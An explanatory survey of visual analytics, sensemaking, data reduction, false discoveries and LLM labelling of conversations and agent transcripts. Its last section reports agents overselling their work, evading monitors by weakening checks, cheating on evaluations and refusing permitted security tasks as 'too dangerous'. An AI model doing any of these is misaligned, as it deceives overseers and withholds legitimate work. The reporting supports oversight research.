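# Human analysts and AI in large-scale data analysis: visual analytics, checking and automation bias

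## What visual analytics is and what the analyst does in it

Visual analytics combines computation with interactive visual displays so that a person can reason about data too large or complex to read. The software cleans, counts, groups and draws the data. The person looks at the display, notices something, and changes the view or the question, which starts another round of computation. Climate scientists, geneticists, fraud investigators and network security analysts work this way.

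### Origins and definition

Visual analytics took shape as a field in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security chartered the National Visualization and Analytics Center to develop it. The centre gave a panel of about 25 researchers and practitioners nine months to write a research plan. The panel spent about half of its workshop time learning from instructors who knew the needs of border guards, emergency crews and intelligence analysts. The plan was published in 2005 as *Illuminating the Path*, edited by James Thomas and Kristin Cook.

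The plan starts from the problem that governments could collect data much faster than anyone could analyse it. The useful information was in a few scattered records, which were incomplete, contradictory and sometimes deliberately false. Thomas and Cook's panel concluded that the work needed human judgement and that software should make the most of it. The panel therefore defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces", which treats charts as a means to reasoning.

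In *Challenges in Visual Data Analysis*, Keim, Mansmann and colleagues at the University of Konstanz adopted the definition but excluded well-defined problems for which a program can calculate the best answer or a good estimate without human help. Those problems should be solved automatically. Interactive displays are for problems where automatic methods fail because the sources conflict or the system lacks an expert's knowledge. The set of problems that need visual analytics therefore changes as automatic methods improve. Keim and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that human knowledge and intuition either resist automation or serve as input for building future automated processes.

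They also proposed an order of work to replace Ben Shneiderman's 1996 rule, which told designers to give an overview first, then let people zoom and filter, then supply details on request. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010), a chapter from a European research project, explains why that rule breaks down on massive data. An overview of hundreds of millions of records either hides the interesting patterns or shows a smear that gives people no idea where to zoom. The new order is "Analyse First - Show the Important - Zoom, Filter and Analyse Further - Details on Demand". In network security, for example, a plot of the raw traffic rarely reveals anything, so the software first computes changes and runs intrusion detection, then displays the suspicious incidents. The analyst picks a small subset of them for closer analysis.

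Under the later rule, an algorithm decides what is important before the person sees anything, so the person loses the coarse view of all the data that Shneiderman's rule provided before any ranking. VisMaster's solution is to alternate between automatic and visual analysis. An analyst who starts with an automatic model should inspect it visually and adjust its settings, and one who starts with charts should confirm any hunch with an automatic analysis. This is supposed to expose misleading intermediate results early, but the chapter offers only a design argument, with no measurements of how often it works.

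### The sensemaking loop

What does the person do all this time? The standard answer comes from Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of the Palo Alto Research Center, who in 2005 published a model of how intelligence analysts work. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, sets out the same model and some of the fieldwork around it, including interviews with ten analysts about a difficult assignment each had handled. The model has two linked loops. In the foraging loop the analyst seeks information, filters it, reads it and extracts the useful parts. In the sensemaking loop proper, the analyst builds up a mental model that fits the evidence, and revises it. (Many writers use "sensemaking loop" for the whole cycle of gathering evidence, organising it, forming explanations and testing them, and so will the pages that follow.)

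Suppose a regional health office finds that its six hospitals admitted 15% more patients in October and November than in the same months a year before, and asks an analyst to find out why.

The analyst starts with all the material that might be relevant to the question: admission records, weekly flu tests, air-quality readings and staff memos. Searching and filtering reduce this to a smaller collection, which Pirolli and Card called the shoebox. The analyst chooses the sources and dates, and the computer runs the queries, joins the tables, removes duplicates and returns about 60,000 admissions.

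The next step, reading and extracting, turns the shoebox into an evidence file. The computer tabulates the admissions by hospital, age, diagnosis and length of stay. The analyst scans the tables, reads a sample of the doctors' notes, and keeps what seems to matter: two of the six hospitals account for most of the rise, many of the extra patients went home within 24 hours, and flu tests started coming back positive earlier than last year.

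The analyst then organizes the evidence into a schema, which Pirolli and Card define as the "re-representation or organized marshaling of the information" for drawing conclusions. Here the schema is a timeline with one line per hospital and outside events marked along it. The computer draws the timeline in a second, but the analyst decided to look at the counts over time. At the two hospitals the count jumps on a single day, 1 October, whereas in an epidemic it would have climbed over weeks.

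To build a case, the analyst now considers three possible explanations: an early flu season, smoke from forest fires, and a change in how the two hospitals record patients kept overnight for observation. The analyst works out what each would imply, and the computer tests the implications, for instance by removing every stay under 24 hours from both years. The excess then falls from 15% to 4%, and the rest is largely people over 70 with chest infections.

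Last, the analyst presents the findings in a briefing, which attributes most of the rise to a new recording rule and the rest, with less confidence, to flu. Software can lay out the charts and draft the text, but the analyst decides how firmly to state each claim and is accountable for it.

The work described so far runs from data up to theory, but analysts also work from theory back down to data. For example, a hospital director reads the briefing and asks about the smoke, so the analyst fetches air-quality readings for a wider area and compares bad-air days with admissions. To confirm the recording rule, the analyst phones the two records offices and asks what changed on 1 October. Pirolli describes real analysts as mixing the two directions as opportunities arise, with many short loops back.

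Every one of these steps takes time, which affects what people do. The National Visualization and Analytics Center drew on foraging theory, in which a person looks for the most information per unit of effort and moves on when a source yields little more. An analyst may therefore never do a check that takes an afternoon. Thomas and Cook's panel saw two ways to reduce the effort. A good display lets analysts quickly see what they would otherwise have to reason out slowly, as the timeline did. The panel also proposed letting software agents do some of the filtering and interpretation "and even reasoning", though such agents could do very little reasoning in 2005, when that phrase was written.

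### Where the model is weak

Pirolli and Card called their diagram notional, and ten interviews in one profession are a narrow base for a general theory of analysis. Critics have raised two other points.

One concerns how explanations arise. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (2018) notes that the loop includes hypotheses but describes little of the reasoning that produces them. In the hospital case, for example, it doesn't explain how the analyst came to think "perhaps they changed the recording rule". VisLab's *VTDP*, a set of design patterns for visual thinking, suggests that major insights rarely come during detailed analysis and are as likely to come on the drive to work, but that the analyst usually has to do the detailed analysis first. The page gives little evidence for this. If it is right, an analyst who hands the detailed work to a machine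 could miss insights that matter more than the hours saved.

Berret and Munzner (2022), in *Iceberg Sensemaking*, object that in Pirolli and Card's account, the analyst deliberately builds schemas only after gathering evidence. They argue that schemas are present from the start, because the analyst arrives with unstated assumptions and the dataset already contains those of whoever designed it. In the hospital case, "admission" looks like a plain fact in a column, but it depends on a rule about which patients count, and that rule changed. The analyst could not have discovered this by charting the column alone. Berret and Munzner therefore want analysts to consider several schemas together and make the tacit ones explicit.

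People tend to favour evidence for the explanation they already hold over evidence for its rivals, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. Pirolli's project tested a remedy, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst sets hypotheses against evidence in a grid and tries to rule hypotheses out. The gains were modest. Pirolli cites a 2004 experiment by Cheikes and colleagues in which everyone showed the bias, but those who used the method distorted the evidence less, and non-experts gained more from it than experts. Putting the grid into software made no further difference to how much evidence people considered or how many hypotheses they produced. A group version reduced the bias when the groups were diverse, but diverse groups did no better than people working alone.

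Even so, the loop remains the field's common framework. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024) used it to sort what analysts wanted from generative AI. Participants compared the AI to a search engine in the foraging loop and, in the second loop, saw it as a way to get help forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them. The loop is also one of two starting points for the design of *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025), a tool for building a story from data.

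### In the loop, or the loop itself

The hospital analyst started every step, and the computer responded. In a mixed-initiative system, either the analyst or the software can start the next step. The software might flag the jump on 1 October unprompted, or propose a fourth explanation, and the analyst might accept the suggestion, reject it or try something else.

The usual phrase for combining analysts and algorithms is "human in the loop", meaning that an algorithm does the work and an expert occasionally gives feedback or a correction. Endert, Hossain and colleagues (2014), in *The human is the loop*, think this arrangement leads to bad tools, because the expert gets results out of context, along with many sliders and settings that make sense only to someone who knows the algorithm. They would start from the cycle the analyst already goes through and redesign the algorithms to fit into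 it and learn from what the analyst does anyway.

Their program ForceSPIRE, for example, lays out text documents on a screen so that similar ones sit close together. An analyst who thinks two reports belong together drags one towards the other. The program identifies which features the two share, gives those features more weight, and rearranges the whole layout. Highlighting a phrase or running a search also adjusts the weights, so the analyst never opens a settings menu.

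A second example uses 1,000 artificial points in the shape of a flower, with four petals and a stalk. A standard grouping method splits the stalk among the petals when set to find four groups, and still cannot separate it cleanly when set to find five. Endert and colleagues instead let the user specify that a fifth group should be formed with points from each of the other four, and the method then puts the whole stalk in its own group.

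The demonstration is attractive, but anyone can see the flower, so the user's expectation is correct. Analysts can't check their expectations about hospital records just by looking. The best objection to the idea is that an analyst who expects a flu outbreak could, with the software's help, adjust the groups until the screen shows one. Implicit learning adds a related difficulty, because the program may infer a different reason from the one a person had for dragging two reports together. Endert and colleagues acknowledge that users may need some feedback on what the system has learned. Their user study suggested that people may not want or need that feedback as explicit weights, though users' comfort with a tool is weak evidence that it inferred the right thing. The researchers propose showing the feedback inside the layout, for instance by colouring words according to their weight.

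In 2014, both camps assumed that a person would keep the analysis going, whether they saw that person as part of the loop or as the loop itself.

### When the machine can turn the loop

Language models have made that assumption false. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write prose and computer code on request. A data agent is a language model that analyses data over several steps by writing code, running it and reacting to the output. Given the health office's question and access to its files, a data agent can query the records, draw the timeline, list rival explanations, remove the short stays and draft the briefing.

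The health office then has an answer and must decide whether to believe it. Verification is the work a person or program does to find out whether a result is right. It is easiest where there is ground truth, a known correct answer to score a judgement against. Researchers can build ground truth into an experiment, but the health office has none, so it has to rely on provenance, the record of which data, code, assumptions and steps produced the result. Thomas and Cook's panel already wanted software to keep such a record, linking each piece of reasoning to the original data and noting how the analyst derived it.

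People may also fail to use the record they have. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong automated advice, as when the agent attributes the whole rise to flu and the office orders vaccines. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the agent never mentions the recording rule and nobody calls the records office.

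Under Keim and colleagues' test, a problem that a program can solve well alone does not need an interactive analyst. But someone still has to know that the program has solved it well, and the person best placed to know used to be the one who had gathered the relevant material, read the notes and drawn the timeline. It is unclear what is left for the analyst to do when a machine can do every step of the loop.

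## How large data sets are reduced to what a person can see

A screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high has about 2.07 million pixels. A table with a billion rows has about 480 rows for each of those pixels, so software must drop or merge most of the rows before anyone looks. The trouble starts well below a billion. On a scatter plot of 100,000 records the dots land on top of one another, and a spot where 500 records coincide can look the same as a spot with one. (Text needs labelling or grouping first, a job that language models now do.)

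Liu, Jiang and Heer (2013), in *imMens*, concluded that the effort of drawing and reading a chart should depend on its chosen resolution, not the number of records. Several methods can achieve this, and each loses different information.

### Binning and aggregation

University of Washington course slides describe the usual method as bin, aggregate, smooth and plot. The program divides each column into intervals, such as five-year age bands, calendar months or squares on a map. It then counts the records in each interval, or calculates the sum, average, minimum or maximum of their values. After optional smoothing, it draws one mark per interval. Ten years of hospital admissions, sorted into 20 age bands and 120 months, become 2,400 numbers, however many admissions there were.

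Liu and colleagues tried this on more than four million check-ins from Brightkite, a service whose users reported where they were. The binned map showed traffic along interstate highways and a long trail across the Gulf of Mexico. The trail came from an account named "Hurricane Ike", which had posted the storm's position in 2008. imMens gives every non-empty bin at least 15% of full colour strength to keep such faint features visible. Without that minimum, a bin with three check-ins would be invisible beside one with 100,000.

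People also want to select January in one chart and see the January records highlighted in all the others. To do that, the program needs counts for combinations of bins. Five columns with 50 bins each have 50⁵, or 312.5 million, combinations. But linking any two charts takes only a few columns at a time, so imMens can store four tables of three columns each, which hold 4 × 50³ = 500,000 counts. On a 2012 laptop, it redrew the linked charts about 50 times a second, whether the data had a thousand records or a billion. Whoever designs the tables decides in advance which questions can be answered quickly. These four tables can't show how the map changes by hour for a chosen month and day, because that requires all five columns at once.

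Binning hides everything inside a bin. In the hospital example, monthly counts would have shown a rise in October but not that it came on a single day, which was the clue to the recording rule. An aggregate can even point the wrong way. Suppose two hospitals each discharge 1,000 patients, and an analyst compares how many return within a month:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 48 of 800 (6%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
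| 70 and over | 46 of 200 (23%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All patients | 94 of 1,000 (9.4%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |

South does better in both age groups but much worse overall, because most of its patients are old and old patients return more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A bar chart of the two totals would be correct, but a manager who acted on it might send investigators to the wrong hospital.

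Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, use the term "summary-structure mismatch" for a correct statistic that misleads when viewed alone. Their program, EDAgent, uses language models to look for these mismatches. It computes a statistic, names something that could make it misleading, such as one extreme value or an uneven subgroup, and draws a chart to check for it. It then keeps, qualifies or reconsiders the original interpretation. Of 87 finished reports, 93.1% got the top mark for checking statistics against charts. But GPT-5.1 gave the marks, and it had also interpreted the charts and written the reports. The evaluation had no rival system and no human check of correctness, so the marks are poor evidence of how many mismatches the program missed.

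### Sampling and early estimates

A sample keeps some records whole and discards the rest. This works very well for averages, because the error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the table. Ten thousand randomly chosen admissions give about as good an estimate of patients' mean age from a table of a million records as from a table of a billion.

A random sample can easily miss rare patterns. If 50 records form a pattern, a 1% random sample misses all 50 with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Stratified sampling, which divides the records into groups and samples within each, protects small groups, but only if someone thought of them beforehand. Liu and colleagues could see neither the highways nor the hurricane on a map drawn from a stratified sample of the Brightkite check-ins, and the symbols still overlapped in busy areas.

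Progressive computation uses a sample that grows while the person watches. The program reads the records in random order, a chunk at a time, and updates the chart after each chunk. To estimate an average, it needs to store only the current average and the number of records read. *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018), a doctoral thesis at Brown University, describes a system that returned approximate answers to every test query within a second, on tables of up to a billion records.

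An analyst who stops early has seen only a sample, which can miss features of the full data. Zgraggen notes that progressive methods save no time when the question concerns the exact maximum or extremely rare outliers, and that even experts misread the usual measures of error. Analysts may also be tempted to stop as soon as the picture looks interesting, which favours chance fluctuations that more data would have smoothed away.

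### Many columns on a flat screen

A table of patient records may have 30 numerical columns, but a chart has two axes. Plotting every pair of columns would take 435 charts. Projection instead gives each record one position on a plane, calculated from all 30 columns.

Principal component analysis, the best-known method, treats each patient's record of 30 measurements as a point in a space with 30 dimensions. After putting the measurements on a comparable scale, the program finds the direction in which the points spread out most and makes it the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the direction, at right angles to the first, with the most remaining spread. The program can calculate how much of the total variation the two axes keep. If they keep 40%, two patients who sit side by side on the chart may be far apart in the 28 directions it leaves out.

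Other methods, such as t-SNE, are designed to keep each record close to its nearest neighbours, even if this distorts longer distances. They often separate groups well, but the size of a group on the screen and the gap between two groups mean little, and different settings can produce a different picture.

Some distortion is unavoidable when data with many dimensions is drawn in two. On a sheet of paper, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. Adding a fourth takes a third dimension, as in a triangular pyramid with equal edges. In 30 dimensions, 31 records can be equally far apart, but any flat picture of them has to place some closer together than others, and a viewer may mistake those for a group.

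### What half a second does

Much of this engineering exists to keep charts fast, though speed may not matter much to someone who might spend a minute thinking about a chart. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2014), Liu and Heer tested whether it does.

Sixteen people with experience of tools such as Excel, R or Tableau used imMens to explore 4.5 million Brightkite check-ins and 140 million records of US flights, with up to 30 minutes for each data set. For one data set, the researchers secretly added 500 milliseconds to every highlight, selection, pan and zoom, so that highlighting linked records took 520 milliseconds instead of 20. A one-second delay had made the tool unusable in pilot tests. Half the participants had the delay in their first session and the rest in their second. The software logged their actions while they thought aloud.

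People worked for about as long with the delay as without it, but they moved the mouse less (p < 0.01), highlighted fewer records and loaded fewer distinct pieces of the data. They also made observations, generalisations and hypotheses at a lower rate, and moved less often between observing and the other kinds of thinking. Those who started with the slow version still made observations and generalisations at a lower rate in the second session, when the delay was gone.

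The study had only sixteen participants, and one of the researchers sorted most of their remarks into categories. More importantly, Liu and Heer counted the remarks without scoring whether they were true, and participants did not have to verify anything. A faster tool helps an analyst produce more findings partly by letting the analyst look at more charts, which also increases the number of false findings.

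### Why searching produces false discoveries

A statistical test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, many researchers treat anything below 5% as a finding. Suppose an analyst runs 100 independent tests and there is no real effect in any of them. The expected number of false positives is 100 × 0.05 = 5. The chance that all 100 tests come out negative is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 99.4%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

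The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0005, and the chance of even one false positive stays at or below 5%. This strict threshold also excludes many real effects.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a more lenient aim. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those the analyst accepts. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit: its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 5%. The analyst finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then accepts it and every smaller one. Suppose the five smallest p-values out of 100 are as follows, and the other 95 all exceed 0.05:

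| Rank | p-value | Limit if the analyst counts 100 tests | Limit if the analyst counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni accepts one of these results and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four. The last column is for an analyst who remembers only the five interesting results and forgets the 95 dull ones. All five now pass, though neither the data nor the tests have changed. Both corrections therefore depend on an honest count. (Neither deals with the separate problem that several defensible models may give different answers.)

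The count has to include comparisons made by eye. Someone who glances at a chart, sees nothing unusual and moves on has made a comparison without calculating a p-value, because they would have reported a pattern if they had seen one. Zgraggen illustrates this with randomly generated donor data. A fundraiser looks at ten years of it, one chart per year, to see whether the thank-you gift affects repeat donations. Nine charts look ordinary, but the other shows noticeably more donors returning in the year the gift was a USB drive. The p-value for that year alone is 0.028, but after a correction for all ten charts it is about 0.3.

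### How often people report patterns that are not real

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people drew wrong conclusions from artificial data, so they knew the ground truth. Twenty-eight students, all with some training in statistics, each spent 15 minutes exploring a table of 300 or 1,000 records about shopping or sleep. They were told to report "any reliable observations". They reported 155 usable insights, and on average over 60% of a person's insights were wrong. Claims that a pattern existed were wrong 74% of the time on average, while claims that none existed were wrong about 2% of the time.

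The researchers then watched the recordings with each participant, using eye-tracking data to reconstruct what the person had compared. They found another 620 comparisons that nobody had reported, four for every reported insight. They tested the reported insights in three ways, all with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Testing them on the same data left a false discovery rate of 11%. Testing them on fresh data, or on the same data with the 620 unreported comparisons added to the count, lowered it to around 5% or 6%.

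The 74% depends heavily on how the researchers built the data. They created one real relationship for every two columns, so a table with 12 columns had six related pairs out of a possible 66. A person who picked pairs at random and called them related would have been wrong 91% of the time. Real analysts' odds should be better, because they often work with columns that someone collected because they were likely to be related. The experiment is stronger evidence that unreported comparisons matter than that most insights in ordinary work are false.

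*Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) raises two other objections, that the students had no reason to be cautious and that their charts gave no indication of uncertainty. It also cites an experiment by Battle and Heer in which people answered specific questions in Tableau and were wrong at most 25% of the time. In Sarma and colleagues' own experiment, 180 people saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing the profits of 20 of a region's 200 stores, and judged which regions were profitable on average. They lost 150 points for each region they wrongly called profitable and gained 50 for each they correctly called profitable, a scheme meant to keep false discoveries below 25%.

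People who saw the raw points made more false positives than a statistician who applied no correction at all. Those who were shown the uncertainty, either as an interval around an average or as a curve of likely values, made fewer than that statistician but more than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have produced. No group kept its false discovery rate below 25%. As the number of charts grew, people's false positive rates stayed about the same, whereas a proper correction would have become stricter.

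### When software does the looking

Software that recommends charts can make comparisons much faster than a person can. If it examines all 66 pairs of 12 columns in each of 20 subgroups, it makes 1,320 comparisons, and about 66 would pass the 5% significance level even if the data were pure noise. As an example, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues report in *Towards Sustainable Insights* that people in their own online survey who go to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in "The Simpsons". If the software shows only the most striking charts, the user can't judge them against the hundreds of dull ones it leaves out.

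The remedy is to have the software count the comparisons. Zgraggen built a recommender with false discovery control into an analysis tool, and added a gauge showing how much of the 5% error budget the user had left. The tool also tried to detect comparisons that users made on their own, which is harder because a user looking at two charts might be comparing their averages, shapes or spreads. In a preliminary test, a program that guessed the type of comparison from what people said aloud was right about 68% of the time.

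Several AI systems from 2026 search for patterns in data and then rank or test them. In one of them, *InsightChain* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model explores a table without a starting question, focuses on a promising pattern, tests it and presents the result. This risks a false discovery because the model tests the pattern on the same table in which it found it, the arrangement that left the most false discoveries in the experiment with students. The tables have a median of about 6,000 rows, so the system could often have set some aside for testing. Sun and colleagues have a language model rate each analysis on its breadth, focus, rigour, communication and charts, but none of these ratings measures whether the finding holds in new data.

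*NotebookRAG* (2026) has a vision model propose insights from charts, then checks them with statistical code written by a language model. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026) scores potential insights by the significance of the pattern, and *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) turns live data into ranked hypotheses. Results that score well by chance collect at the top of any such ranking, so a high score means little unless the reader knows how many candidates the system compared.

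Some recent work accounts for the number of tests run. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies false discovery rate control, with a limit of 10%, to AI agents that look for patterns in another model's behavior. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, goes further and prevents an AI research system from running a test through the official route without recording it.

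The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, whereas an AI agent tests one idea after another. Sargsyan therefore uses a method called LORD, which sets the p-value limit for each test from a total allowance of 5%. Each test uses up some of the allowance and each discovery restores some, so the limit falls during a run of failures and rises after a success. In Sargsyan's example, the first hypothesis has a limit of 0.00027 and passes with a p-value of 0.00009. That raises the limit for the second to 0.00247. The second has a p-value of 0.048, so it fails, though it would have passed an ordinary 5% test. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at 5% gave a false discovery rate of 41%, while Sargsyan's system kept it near 1%. A rate so far below the 5% target suggests that the rule is strict and will miss some real effects.

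The system also keeps the validation data away from the code that the language model writes. Glances at charts are hard to count, but here they cannot bias the validation tests because the charts show other data. In the 2025 design, the strongest form of this separation was a sandbox that did not contain the validation files. It had been tested, but the main program did not yet use it. The separation also uses up data, because each hypothesis gets its own share of the validation records. If 6,000 rows were divided among 2,000 hypotheses, each test would have three rows.

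## How language models label and group text at scale

Before analysts can chart a million conversations, they need to turn each text into values that a program can count. Conversations don't come with these values, unlike hospital admission records, which already have a column of dates that a program can use to count admissions by month. Researchers used to pay students or crowd workers to label texts one at a time. Language models now do much of this work and also propose the categories.

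### From conversations to a map

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to know what people used Claude for without having employees read their chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the five-step system the company built.

First, Clio extracts facets, which are individual attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code computes some facets, such as the number of turns, and a language model writes those that require reading the conversation, such as a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted. For example, someone in a public collection of chats asked in broken English how to stop a training run from using so much of a graphics chip (GPU). Clio summarised this as a request for help with reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model.

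Second, Clio groups similar summaries. A separate model converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the lists into k groups, where the analyst chooses k. It treats each list as a point, places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum without clear gaps, so the border between two clusters is partly arbitrary.

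Third, a language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. Fourth, the system groups the clusters into broader categories, and groups those into still broader ones. The graphics-chip question went into a cluster about technical guidance on developing language models, then into one about machine learning algorithms, and finally into "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A philosophical question about which everyday concepts are real ended up in the same top category, which is so broad that analysts can learn almost nothing from its size.

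In the last step, the analyst browses the clusters as a tree or as a map on which nearby clusters have related topics. The map is a projection, so it distorts distances in the ways described earlier. The analyst can colour the clusters by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused. In a million conversations, the largest top-level category was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of conversations. The designers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

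Grouping texts can reveal patterns that no single text contains. Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, sent from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

Authorised staff could trace a cluster back to accounts and conversations for that investigation, but analysts can't in ordinary use. The models leave out personal details, the system drops clusters with too few users, and another model audits the descriptions. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the share containing private information fell from about 10% in the raw text to 1.5% in the summaries and to none in the cluster descriptions. Researchers have since targeted *Clio*'s privacy layers, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) deals with extracting private information from such summaries. The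 protection also limits analysts, who can't open a surprising cluster and read what people wrote.

### How accurate the map is

The analyst therefore has to rely on tests that someone else ran. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as drug manufacturing, it got 84% right. People also checked the separate steps on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

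The 94% figure probably overstates Clio's performance. Claude wrote each artificial chat to fit a topic, whereas real users move between subjects, and the reviewers found that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the topics discussed. The researchers also supplied the 20 correct topics, so the test measured only whether Clio could sort chats into them. When Clio had to devise its own headings, most were sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

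Anthropic has since used its privacy-preserving tool to study how much autonomy people give AI agents across millions of interactions. The company has also run a pilot that gave outside researchers access to aggregate usage data.

Another approach leaves the grouping to the analyst. *VisPile*, by Coscia and Endert, describes a program for intelligence analysts, who traditionally sort documents into piles as they read. The analyst drags documents into piles, and a language model searches the collection, summarises a pile or answers questions about it. The program displays every prompt word for word and links extracted facts to the documents they came from. Six professional analysts tried it on 845 news reports about a fictional kidnapping. Their feedback was useful for design but did not measure accuracy. An analyst could not sort a collection as large as a million conversations this way.

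### Reading what AI agents did

The same methods now help researchers study AI systems. Like data agents, AI agents work through a task in many steps and may use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it issued and their output. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

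Researchers want to read transcripts because a test score doesn't show why a model succeeded or failed. GPT-4o solved 68.6% of the tasks in InterCode, a benchmark for coding agents. *Introducing Docent* reports that some of the software packages the agent tried to use were missing from the test environment, and that installing them raised the score to 78%. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. A summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page attributes the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's.

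Both findings came from Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce that summarises, clusters and searches agent transcripts. In its current version, a researcher describes a question to a coding agent, which writes an analysis plan. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of executable step. A query step selects transcripts by recorded facts, such as the model's name or whether the run succeeded. A reading step sends each selected transcript to a language model with a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. Another reading step can then cluster the answers by cause.

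The researcher can inspect the steps and approve the reading steps before they run, though an account setting can make this approval automatic. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains this design by noting that coding agents make subtle mistakes, such as misreading data or choosing convenient examples, that don't show in the final output. In a demonstration that took about 15 minutes, a plan selected 200 successful runs from a software engineering benchmark and used GPT-5.5 to flag those that looked like cheating.

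The person then reads the flagged runs, with citations to the relevant passages, and can easily spot a false flag. Missed cases are harder to spot because nobody opens the unflagged transcripts.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, tell researchers to read some transcripts by hand before automating anything. In their example, agents scored surprisingly low on a set of computer security puzzles. They read some of the failed runs and found that agents had declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". They then wrote a scanner, a program that searches transcripts for a pattern, to look for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others because different models refused in different words. Its count would have looked reasonable to someone who had not read any of the transcripts.

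They also suggest sampling runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly and runs that nearly hit a limit, and oversampling rare but important cases. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that such tools helped the centre find and fix examples of cheating in its own tests.

A language model can recognise a refusal that contains none of the expected words, but the results depend on which model is used. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) tried three models as the judge in one scanner and found the choice of model "consequential".

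Researchers at Transluce used a model judge to estimate how often coding agents misbehave in real work. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, they collected 8,600 sessions and wrote detailed rules for two behaviours: overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens a check on its work without permission. Claude Opus 5 applied the rules and found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

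The researchers refined the rules on 100 random sessions, mainly by checking cases that the judge had rated severe. They also had a second model argue for an innocent explanation of each severe case. These checks remove false flags but do little to find cases the judge missed. At a rate of 2%, 100 random sessions would contain about two severe cases, too few to show how many the judge misses. The researchers acknowledge that lies by omission were harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because finding them requires checking the whole transcript. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agent could break. The 1.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a typical user would experience.

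METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) shows that unflagged agent runs can still include many cases of misbehaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had people review 2,690 runs and found misbehaviour in 1,676. It believed another 8,229 runs were harmless but had not checked them thoroughly, and estimated that 6% of those labels, or about 490, were wrong. METR left the unreviewed runs out when it tested monitoring systems.

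### How labelling errors change conclusions

Some labelling errors are random and others are systematic. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety filters, they found that the filters often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful. A researcher who used those flags to compare gamers with other users would find a difference that the filters had created. Random errors usually make a real difference look smaller. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors can bias results even when accuracy is high. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines one systematic error, a bias in models towards socially desirable answers, and finds that it materially distorts estimates of how common something is.

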